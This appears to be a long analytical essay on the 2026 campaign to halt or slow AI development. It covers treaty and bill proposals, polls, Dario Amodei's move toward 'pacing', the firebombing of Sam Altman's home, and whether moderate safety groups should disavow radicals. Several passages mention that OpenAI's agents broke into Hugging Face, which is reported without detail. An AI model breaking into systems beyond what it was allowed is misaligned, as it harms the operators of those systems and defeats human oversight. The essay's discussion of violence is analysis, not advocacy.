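| Yudkowsky in *TIME*, March 2023 | All large training runs | Indefinitely | Chip tracking, and air strikes if necessary |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | The race to superintelligence, including research | No fixed end | A treaty, monitored chips, and force as a last resort |
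| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it | Not specified |
| MIRI draft treaty, November 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | Possibly decades | Inspections and sanctions, then stronger measures |

The research ban is the most unusual part of the draft treaty, but the rest would not last long without it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. The leading models now take about 10²⁷ operations to train, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, which is 1,000 times the treaty's limit. The time before someone could train an equally capable model within the limit is:

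t = log(1,000) ÷ log(3) ≈ 6.3 years

A halt that restricted only chips would therefore start to fail in a little over six years, if the trend continued. Scher and colleagues also think that a Chinese company would catch up after only about six months if America paused without China. They admit that no government is yet willing to sign such a treaty and propose building up to it in stages.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took a similar demand to Congress in September 2026. Their bill, summarised in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Offenders could face 20 years in prison, and companies dissolution. The bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", a much lower threshold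 than MIRI's, so it could cover systems that companies are close to releasing.

### Whether the demand is radical

In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". Roughly eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

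People who want AI development slowed may not want it halted. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 poll under a headline saying that Americans want to slow AI development "but not stop it". Opposition seems stronger in a 2025 survey commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In that survey, 64 percent of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who would accept superintelligence with proof of safety and people who never would. Pollsters do not seem to have asked about air strikes, a ban on research or a halt lasting decades.

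Governments are much further from the campaigners' position than the public is. President Trump told the United Nations in September, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. It also quoted supporters at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though neither company has endorsed a ban.

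The public therefore sees slowing down as a moderate demand, while the president sees it as a radical one. Both probably see a long halt as radical.

### How company leaders came to ask for a slowdown

The change is clearest in the requests of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In January 2026 he thought transparency laws were the right place to start, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that by June he wanted mandatory tests for dangerous abilities.

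On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by early August. The signatories asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

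Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He proposed first giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, then having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and then coordinating with other governments, including authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

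Trump refused. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that he said "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Companies could sign it without slowing down. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company abandoning its promises could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

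On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. The law would also let the government block training if safeguards fell behind. InfoCom reports that Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What Amodei wanted |
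|---|---|
| January | Transparency laws |
| June | Mandatory testing |
| July | Tools for slowing down, in case they are needed |
| September | Slower progress, by agreement |
| November | Legal limits on speed |

Supporters of a ban were unimpressed by the proposal. Casar replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI said nothing in it would stop progress from speeding up dramatically.

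### Four explanations for the change

If the halt campaign shifted the range of acceptable opinion, the shift should have followed its main publications, and the new proposals should resemble them. Other explanations predict different timing and wording.

| Explanation | Expected timing | Expected wording |
|---|---|---|
| The halt campaign | After March 2023 or autumn 2025 | Ideas taken from the halt texts, or a claim to be milder than a halt |
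| The summer's incidents | Soon after 21 July 2026 | References to the break-ins |
| Faster progress | Once AI began to speed up AI research | A focus on automated research |
| Company interests | When rules would hurt rivals or please investors | Rules that cost the speaker little |

The timing is weak evidence that the halt campaign had an influence. Amodei was still asking only for transparency three months after the superintelligence statement. The July letter came 40 months after the letter calling for a six-month pause, but a week after OpenAI's disclosure.

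The incidents cannot explain everything either. Amodei had already asked for more in June, and organisers may have needed longer than a week to collect more than 1,100 signatures across rival companies. The July request also concerned automated AI development, not break-ins, so faster progress explains it better. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had warned that people might lose control of systems that could fully build their own successors. The waiting period in Amodei's November proposal targets the same problem. In September he gave both faster progress and the Hugging Face attack as his reasons, though a chief executive's account of his own motives is not strong evidence.

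Critics have offered opposite versions of the self-interest argument. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. After the November essay, OhmyNews suggested that Amodei wanted everyone to slow down because Google was catching up. If Anthropic would have a reason to call for a slowdown whether it was ahead or being overtaken, self-interest does little to predict when it would do so.

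Self-interest better explains the limits of what Amodei wants. A draft bill from Anthropic leaked in October, and Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says it contained none of the measures in the November essay. He told readers to judge the company by its lobbying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, as telling critics of the draft that the pacing ideas were too new to put into a bill. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, accused Anthropic of lobbying for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to burden smaller companies. But Anthropic has also delayed its own next model, which puts it at a real disadvantage if competitors do not wait.

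Faster progress probably started the change, and the incidents sped it up. The halt campaign may have influenced how people understood the incidents. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) note in *Automation and its Discontents* that people often dispute what an AI accident means, and that those who profit from AI can call it a fixable glitch. Amodei instead treated the attack as a warning about more capable systems. Yudkowsky had spent years making that kind of argument, but so had many researchers who never asked for a halt.

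### What the 2026 texts borrow

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and writes that pacing "does not mean halting". He mentions the 2023 call for a pause only to say that it "made little sense back then", because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about safety. He may have been using the halt campaign to make his own plan look moderate, as the contrast effect would suggest. But a company about to sell shares would have had good reason to rule out a halt even if nobody had proposed one.

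Amodei's proposals more closely resemble the work of moderate policy researchers. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 GovAI paper by Alaga and Schuett, suggested that developers test their models for dangerous abilities, pause when a model fails and resume once safeguards are adequate. Amodei's plan similarly ties progress to safeguards, and he has adopted neither MIRI's decades-long halt nor its research ban. However, the GovAI paper appeared several months after the letter calling for a six-month pause, so the letter could have helped put pausing on the moderates' agenda.

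The Sanders–Casar bill is a better candidate for direct influence. It would ban superintelligence, impose a pause and require efforts to seek international agreements, and campaigners for a halt had already proposed all three. Most reports date its unveiling to 23 September, after Amodei's first essay, though MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* says Sanders introduced it on 3 September. If the earlier date is right, a ban was already before Congress when Amodei published his plan. But he had been asking for more since June, so the bill cannot have started the change.

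### When extinction claims hurt modest rules

Talk of extinction may also have made ordinary regulation harder to pass. The best example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to write safety plans for models costing more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. The bill would not have paused AI development, but one of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. So opponents could present the bill as the work of people who expected AI to kill everyone. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said such regulation rested on an illusion of existential risk.

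Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in risky settings. Technology companies had also lobbied against it, and they would have disliked the costs whatever its sponsors believed. The extinction claims gave opponents an argument, but nobody has shown that those claims changed the outcome.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. He signed it less than two weeks after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, so some regulation was still possible despite prominent extinction claims. But SB 53 was considerably weaker than the bill he had vetoed, which may be why he signed it.

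## How opponents use radicals against moderates

Opponents of California's SB 1047 made a fairly modest bill look extreme by pointing to what one of its sponsors believed. An act of violence gives opponents much more to point to. A movement's organised opponents, known as a counter-movement, can then encourage guilt by association instead of waiting for the public to make the connection.

Suppose a man who once attended a Shut It Down meeting in the invented river town smashes the fertiliser plant's windows. The plant's operator could use him against Friends of the River in four steps:

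1. It puts his photograph in its advertisements.
2. It calls him an "anti-factory extremist", a phrase vague enough to cover anyone who wants the plant to pollute less.
3. It repeats the phrase until reporters start using it.
4. It asks the council not to meet anti-factory extremists, and asks donors not to fund them.

The operator has never claimed that Friends of the River broke a window, but the group may lose its meetings and its money anyway.

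The second step relies on confusing the probability that someone who smashes windows worries about the river with the probability that someone who worries about the river smashes windows. If 6,000 residents worry about the river and the only person who smashed windows was one of them, the first probability is 100% and the second is 1 in 6,000. Widening the category to include more moderates also brings in more people who know that the description doesn't fit them.

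### The Unabomber billboard

In May 2012, the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank in Illinois that disputes mainstream climate science, tried to discredit far too broad a group, everyone who believes in global warming, by linking them to a murderer. Its digital billboard beside a motorway near Chicago showed Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose homemade bombs had killed three people and injured 23, with the caption "I still believe in Global Warming. Do you?" Heartland planned to use Charles Manson and Fidel Castro next.

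Heartland took the billboard down after about a day. James Sensenbrenner, a Republican congressman due to speak at its climate conference, had threatened to stay away. Heartland's president, Joseph Bast, called the billboard an experiment and refused to apologise.

The insurer State Farm and the drinks company Diageo stopped funding the Heartland Institute, and other insurers followed. Heartland's insurance project staff left to found a separate think tank, the R Street Institute. Forecast the Facts, a group that was urging companies to leave, estimated that Heartland had lost $825,000 in expected corporate donations for the year, more than a third of what it had planned to raise from companies. The billboard may not have been the only cause, since a climate scientist had leaked Heartland's internal documents in February and General Motors had withdrawn its support before the billboard went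 up.

About two-thirds of Americans believed in global warming at the time, so Heartland had compared most of the country to a murderer. It had also insulted insurers, who have to plan for storms and floods. Heartland survived, but it had hurt itself more obviously than it hurt climate scientists. The British ministers who tied Labour to Just Stop Oil were more careful, since the party and the group did share a policy and a donor.

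### The attacks of April 2026

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It started a small fire but injured nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to kill anyone inside.

Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with attempted murder* (2026) reports that the state charges included two counts of attempted murder, one for Sam Altman and one for a security guard. Federal prosecutors added explosives and firearm charges. The defendant pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty to attempted murder* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused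 of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026) reports that his lawyer later said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and that in July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

The evidence ties the suspect to fears of extinction much more closely than to any organisation. Police found a document on him titled "Your Last Warning", which discussed "our impending extinction", called for the killing of AI executives and investors, and listed names and addresses, according to the Justice Department announcement reprinted in HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman's Home and OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

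PauseAI said the attacker had joined its public Discord server, an online chat forum, about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, but had no other involvement. In one message he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction fears* (2026) reports that a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. After the attack, a moderator banned him and began deleting his messages, as is usual with a ban, but stopped after realising that investigators might need them. If the moderator had deleted them all, opponents could have accused PauseAI of destroying evidence.

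*The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly of the anti-AI movement* (Duffy, 2026) reports that, according to Stop AI, the suspect had asked on the group's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. This doesn't show that Stop AI encouraged the attack, but it gave reporters a group to name. An early update to The Decoder's article called the suspect "likely a Pause AI follower", and a later one added PauseAI's denial.

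Two days after the attack, the San Francisco Standard reported an apparent second attack on Altman's home. Police had arrested two people for negligently firing a gun, and OpenAI said the incident had nothing to do with Altman. Anyone who had already blamed AI safety groups for both incidents would have been wrong about at least the second.

The other attack came a few days before the one on Altman's home. Duffy reports that someone fired shots at night into the Indianapolis home of city councilman Ron Gibson. Gibson found a note at his door reading "no data centers". The city had recently approved a data centre in his district. The note suggests a motive, but it doesn't connect the shooting to an organisation or to fears of extinction. People oppose data centres because of noise, water use and electricity bills, and many of them have probably never heard of PauseAI.

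Duffy treats both attacks as the work of a fringe of the anti-AI movement, though nobody has shown that either attacker was acting for any group in it. The Stanford sociologist Doug McAdam told her that it is "not unusual" for such movements to "produce a radical flank". Even a lone attacker could harm the moderates, because the public may not care whether the attacker was acting for a group.

### Who blamed whom

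Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, argued that irresponsible criticism of AI has real-world consequences, according to The News International's *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn in 'anti-AI movement'*. The same article quotes an OpenAI employee named Wolfe, who condemned the violence but thought it was bad "to lump all AI critics together as 'doomers'".

Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". But he also suggested that a critical profile in *The New Yorker*, which investigated him and his company, may have contributed to the attack, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty Plea* (2026). If publishing such a profile makes a magazine partly responsible for an attack, publishing almost any serious criticism of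 a powerful person could too.

PauseAI called violence "antithetical to everything we stand for", and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also condemned it. PauseAI added that without peaceful ways to act, worried people might act alone. This is plausible, but the suspect had found a peaceful group two years earlier, so his case is poor evidence that such groups prevent violence. Stop AI had already faced similar questions over Kirchner's disappearance.

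The Justice Department did not blame any activist group in its announcement. US Attorney Craig Missakian said that prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that the suspect had meant to change public policy or coerce officials. The Associated Press quoted his statement about domestic terrorism without that condition.

### The "doomer" label

A "doomer" is someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. The word could describe Eliezer Yudkowsky fairly well, but commentators also apply it to people who only want companies to test their models. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) called the suspect an "AI doomer" in its headline, so a reader could see the same word in a crime report and in an argument about testing rules.

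White House officials were dismissing AI safety concerns long before the attack. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That August David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. In October he accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to get regulations that suited it. Opponents evidently didn't need a violent act to make this kind of accusation, or even a target that opposed AI, since Anthropic builds some of the most capable models in the world.

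### Political money and subpoenas

Leading the Future, a political committee, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents but does not pause AI development.

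The committee opposed Bores because of his AI law, but some of its advertisements attacked his past work for Palantir, a company whose software helps the government deport immigrants. This suggests that its strategists did not think calling him a "doomer" would lose him many votes. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, so being associated with caution may not hurt a candidate much.

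OpenAI used a different association, with Elon Musk, when it subpoenaed its critics. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Musk, the company demanded documents from at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute, to find out whether he was behind them. The question had some basis for some groups, since Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case and he had given money to the Future of Life Institute years earlier. But Encode's Nathan Calvin said that his group took no money from Musk and that OpenAI had also asked for his private messages about SB 53. Answering a subpoena is expensive for a small charity, even one with nothing to hide.

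### Anthropic's monitoring of activists

In September 2026 the journalist Daniel Boguslaw reported in the *American Prospect* that Anthropic was building a system to monitor activists. His best evidence came from the company itself. In a podcast recorded in 2025, Anthropic's security managers described using Samdesk, a risk-detection service, to follow protests. Samdesk once gave them an hour's warning that a protest had moved to an earlier time, so they took an executive into a hotel by a service entrance. In August 2026 Anthropic advertised for someone to "identify, assess, track, and investigate" threats, listing activism alongside terrorism and crime.

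Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach. The manager he quotes spoke of "predictive and preventative" security, which could mean anything from planning a route around a march to keeping files on people who attend it. The podcast shows route planning. The advertisement could also cover keeping files on protesters, but it does not show that Anthropic has done so.

Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw. In July it had told *The Wall Street Journal* that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to catch escalation early. The company had reason to worry. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that someone was going to kill an executive. Another man, who allegedly threatened to skin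 employees' children, was complaining about a supposed theft, so a threat against an AI company may have nothing to do with AI safety.

Anthropic also told police that a man had written to its chatbot, Claude, saying he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". The man told the San Francisco Standard that he was joking. Anthropic would not show police the messages, which made it harder for them to judge the threat. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for the company because it could be liable if it kept quiet and a crime followed. But he thought this risk of liability gave AI companies a reason to report too many people, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*.

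Monitoring could harm moderates if a company treats a lawful protest as an early sign of violence and passes that judgement to the police. The harm would be greater if governments then wrote that view of protest into law, as they did with animal activists. Boguslaw fears that officials might do this after designating AI as critical infrastructure. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which he calls an AI booster but which also lobbies for AI safety rules, is one group asking for that designation. A moderate group could therefore help create powers that the authorities later use against its allies.

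The phrase "anti-tech extremism" carries a similar risk, since it could cover both a firebomber and someone who wants fewer data centres. The experts in Combs (2026), *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, partly blame the industry's supporters, warning that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate.

### Whether extinction warnings share the blame

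The critics' argument doesn't require any AI safety group to have called for violence. It can be put in five premises:

1. Some prominent people claim that AI companies will almost certainly kill everyone unless somebody stops them.
2. Many people think violence is justified if it is the only way to prevent mass killing.
3. Someone who believes the claim, and has given up on politics, may therefore conclude that he should attack the people building AI.
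4. When millions of people hear the claim, those who make it can foresee that a few will reason this way.
5. People share responsibility for harm that they foreseeably make more likely without a good enough reason.

The alleged document gives the third premise some support, because it combined a warning of extinction with a call to kill. The fourth premise is also stronger than it looks, because the claim need not affect many people:

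extra attacks = number of people who hear the claim × average rise in each person's chance of attacking

If 10 million people hear a message and it raises their chance of committing an attack by an average of one in 10 million, we should expect one extra attack. The defence's account of psychosis does not refute this, since a speaker with a large audience can foresee that some listeners will be ill.

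The fifth premise is the weakest, because it depends on whether the speaker has a good reason. If the danger is real, keeping quiet about it could lead to far more deaths than speaking. A doctor who warns of an epidemic isn't responsible for a patient who attacks a laboratory, if the warning was honest and careful. If the speaker is badly wrong about the danger, the case against him is stronger. People therefore can't settle whether he is to blame without settling how dangerous AI is, though they often argue about blame instead.

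The second premise also applies only if violence would work. An attack on one executive leaves the company, its rivals and their models in place, and it makes the victim more sympathetic. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, TheZvi writes that such violence would be immoral even if it were effective, and adds, "Nothing hurts your cause more." Yudkowsky's call for air strikes on rogue data centres is harder to defend on this point, because it does endorse force. But he was proposing that governments enforce an international agreement, and that gives private citizens no right to attack data centres themselves.

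The targets of the threats have also warned of extinction. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis all signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If warning of extinction is enough to share the blame, they share it too. A critic could fairly reply that a *risk* of extinction is a milder claim than near-certainty. But by that standard the policy institutes and most other moderates are not to blame either, because they claim no more than the executives did.

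TheZvi argues that the Instagram comments cheering the attack came from the general public, for reasons unrelated to extinction risk. He also notes that threats against public figures have risen across American politics. Warnings about AI may have influenced the choice of target more than whether an attack happened.

### Signs of damage to the moderates

Events after April provide only indirect evidence of whether the association worked. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, the Sanders–Casar bill and the unions' support for a freeze all came after the attacks. If officials and allies had come to see concern about AI as extremism, fewer of them would probably have taken these steps.

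However, the Hugging Face break-in happened in the same period and gave people a new reason to worry, which could have concealed a loss of support from the April attacks. PauseAI's published sign-up figures start in the summer, so they can't show whether recruitment fell in April.

Losses of money or access would be even harder to see, since donors who drop a grant rarely say why. British ministers publish lists of their meetings with outside organisations, so a researcher could at least count how often they met AI safety groups before and after the attack. The researcher would also need to count meetings with AI companies, in case ministers had become more interested in AI generally.

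## Whether moderate AI safety groups should distance themselves from radicals

Moderate groups have to decide what to say about radicals long before anyone can measure the effect. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) came out on the day of the firebombing and called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". That was an easy decision, but it is harder to know how to treat a blockade or a peaceful campaign for a permanent halt.

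A moderate group may want to distance itself from violence and threats, from illegal but nonviolent direct action, or from radical demands made lawfully. A reason to reject one of these may not apply to the others. For example, an institute that condemns firebombing can still discuss a radical treaty proposal with the people who wrote it.

It also has more choices than condemning radicals or supporting them.

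| Option | Example from AI safety |
|---|---|
| Silence | None on record, since silence rarely makes the news |
| Stating its own position | PauseAI forbids its members to break the law |
| Criticising an act | The Future of Life Institute condemned the attack on Altman's home |
| Disavowing a group | PauseAI US said it had not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI's founding |
| Refusing joint events or other cooperation | Elmore removed Stop AI's future founders from PauseAI |
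| Open alliance | PauseAI organised a London march with Pull the Plug |

Groups can combine these, as PauseAI does.

### The case for distance

The public can prefer moderates to radicals only if it can tell them apart. A disavowal should make that easier, as it seems to have done in the Texas women's movement. But no experiment seems to have varied whether moderates disavow radicals, and the effect of the 1966 disavowals of Black Power on donations is unclear. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, the moderates gained support without mentioning the radicals, so a disavowal may add little when reporters already distinguish the two groups.

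Moderate groups can probably condemn radicals without losing any benefit the radicals bring them. The sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy that radical outbursts have sometimes made moderates more credible, and that the AI movement was gaining leverage even as people criticised its fringe. He was speaking a week after the firebombing, so he was judging from history rather than from research on AI groups.

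Distance may also protect a group's access to officials. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired the podcaster John Sherman to run its public engagement. According to Transformer, it parted ways with him after it emerged that he had called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the danger. Few legislators would want to meet an organisation whose spokesman had said that. The Center protected its name, but Sherman stayed in the movement and started his own group to warn the public about extinction.

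Staff and volunteers also suffer from the association. Elmore was travelling to Washington to meet members of Congress when reporters began asking her about the firebombing, even though she had broken with Stop AI's founders two years earlier. She told Goldman that she felt "really smeared". Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said some of its members were anxious about the connection. In an online discussion of PauseAI, one commenter argued that disclaimers could not separate the reputations of PauseAI and PauseAI US because their names are so similar.

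Moderate groups can also use a disavowal to answer opponents, particularly if it contains facts that reporters can check. For example, PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) describes how little the suspect had to do with the group.

Rejecting violence won't satisfy every critic of PauseAI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long followed PauseAI and Stop AI, told Goldman that Elmore has never advocated violence. Weiss-Blatt instead blames warnings of imminent extinction, which are PauseAI's main message and which she thinks can radicalise anxious young people.

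The movement's own followers also hear what it says about violence. Stop AI says the suspect quit posting on its forum after learning that talk of violence would get him banned. A clear rule can keep such talk off a forum, but if the charges against him are true, the rule did not change his mind.

### The case against distance

Publicly disavowing a radical group can draw attention to it. Many officials have probably never heard of Stop AI. If an institute denounces one of the group's blockades, those officials learn that the group exists and that someone might confuse it with the institute. This objection doesn't apply to denouncing the firebombing, which was already national news.

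Public quarrels also harm a small movement. At the London march in February 2026, PauseAI's Maxime Fournes told the crowd, "We do not agree on everything," but said they had all concluded that AI should slow down, according to Transformer. In March, members of PauseAI and another group, QuitGPT, joined a Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* puts the crowd at nearly 200 and reports that Guido Reichstadter took part. Elmore, who had expelled him from PauseAI, gave a speech, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Speaking at a march doesn't mean working with everyone who attends, but onlookers could hardly have known about the split between the two.

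Some activists think a movement needs both moderates and radicals. A chart from the Ulex Project (2021), adapted from the work of the American activist Bill Moyer, divides activists into roles. Some lobby and bring lawsuits, some organise large numbers of ordinary people, and some use civil disobedience to draw attention to a problem. Robb Willer, one of the researchers behind *The activist's dilemma*, gave a reason for dividing the work in an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business. He said activists want both attention and public support, and "it's just very hard to do both of those things at once."

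On this view, lobbyists who denounce a blockade are attacking people whose work they need. But Moyer's law-breakers are nonviolent, and another of his roles partly serves to protect the movement from charges of extremism. The chart is a training aid and doesn't show that movements with every role filled are more likely to win.

Staying quiet may not protect moderates from conflict within the movement. Stop AI has disrupted other safety advocates' events and criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky, who himself wants an indefinite halt. Lawful groups also criticise others in the field. ControlAI spends more than 500 words of its published plan criticising Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety work.

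A group that condemns every crime by someone who fears AI may also seem to accept some responsibility for those crimes. PauseAI tried to avoid this when it condemned the firebombing by adding in the same statement that it was "opportunistic" to use the crime against peaceful campaigners. The attack was so prominent that reporters would have asked PauseAI about it anyway, and silence would have left its critics to explain it. Silence is easier to defend after a minor blockade that nobody has asked about.

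### Wanting a pause without supporting PauseAI

It can be dishonest for moderates to distance themselves from radicals if they privately want the same things. Early in President Trump's second term, a student asked on an AI safety forum why so many people who wanted AI development to slow down did not publicly support PauseAI.

People who really disagree with PauseAI can criticise it without hiding anything, and some of the replies expressed such disagreement. One commenter objected to proposals on PauseAI's website, including government approval for training any model with more than about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). He said he could train a model of that size himself. The site also proposed banning models expected to score above 86 percent on a standard test of knowledge unless their developers could guarantee safety, although existing models had already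 passed that score without causing harm. Another commenter thought a pause would push research into secret military programmes.

Other reasons were tactical. One commenter thought that supporting a pause would use up political capital, because opponents would cite that support whenever a group asked for something modest, such as transparency rules. Another person replied that people were dismissing even the idea of a pause, which made other strong proposals harder to discuss. A supporter of PauseAI US admitted that backing the group made him feel silly, because protests seem low-status compared with research and policy reports.

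The thread isn't evidence of how common each reason is, because people chose whether to comment. The honesty problem arises mainly with the tactical reasons. An institute can lobby for transparency rules without stating its views on other issues. But its director is lying if she thinks AI development should pause and tells a minister that only extremists want a pause.

### Too mild for the danger

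Others in the movement think it should worry less about looking extreme. Pho describes a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency and their openness to drastic measures. During the hunger strikes of 2025, Dazed asked Michaël Trazzi whether more people might put their bodies or freedom on the line. "That's the goal," he replied, adding that protests might become more drastic as people grew more desperate.

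The researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, says she thinks her colleagues worry too much about involving the public and about over-regulating AI, when under-regulating it would be far worse. She does not call for disruptive protest. *The AI safety movement needs normies* similarly argues that the field raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into political action.

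The size of the danger does not by itself make drastic tactics a good idea. The value of a protest depends on:

change in the chance of preventing a disaster × harm the disaster would do

People who are sure that AI could kill everyone still need to know whether a blockade makes good laws more or less likely, because a greater danger increases both the benefit of a blockade that helps and the harm of one that backfires.

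### One decision with invented numbers

Suppose an AI policy group works with 40 legislators' offices and has 2,000 committed supporters. Protesters block the doors of an AI company, and the group has to decide whether to disavow the blockade in public. It values its relationship with each office at £10,000 a year and each supporter at £500 a year. It makes three assumptions about a public disavowal:

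- An office that already connects the group with the blockade becomes 30 percentage points less likely to cut contact.
- An office that had not made the connection becomes 5 points more likely to cut contact, because the statement raises the subject.
- Three percent of supporters, or 60 people, leave because they sympathise with the protesters.

If q is the share of offices that already connect the group with the blockade, then:

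gain = 40 × £10,000 × [0.30q − 0.05(1 − q)] − 60 × £500 = £140,000q − £50,000

The group should disavow the blockade if q is above about 36 percent, and stay silent otherwise.

It could also reply privately to any office that asks. Suppose half of the offices that have made the connection ask about it, a private reply reassures them as well as a public one would, and no supporters leave. The gain is then £60,000q.

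| Offices that already make the connection | Public disavowal | Private replies only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −£36,000 | +£6,000 |
| 40% | +£6,000 | +£24,000 |
| 60% | +£34,000 | +£36,000 |
| 80% | +£62,000 | +£48,000 |

The choice between a public disavowal and silence depends mostly on q. The break-even point would rise to 57 percent if an office were worth only £5,000 and fall to 25 percent if it were worth £20,000. It would fall to 21 percent if the group lost 1 percent of its supporters instead of 3, and rise to 57 percent if it lost 6. None of these changes alone would alter the answer when q is 10 percent or 60 percent. Asking a few trusted legislative staff whether anyone has connected the group with the blockade might therefore settle the question faster than arguing about how much legislators or supporters matter, as people often do.

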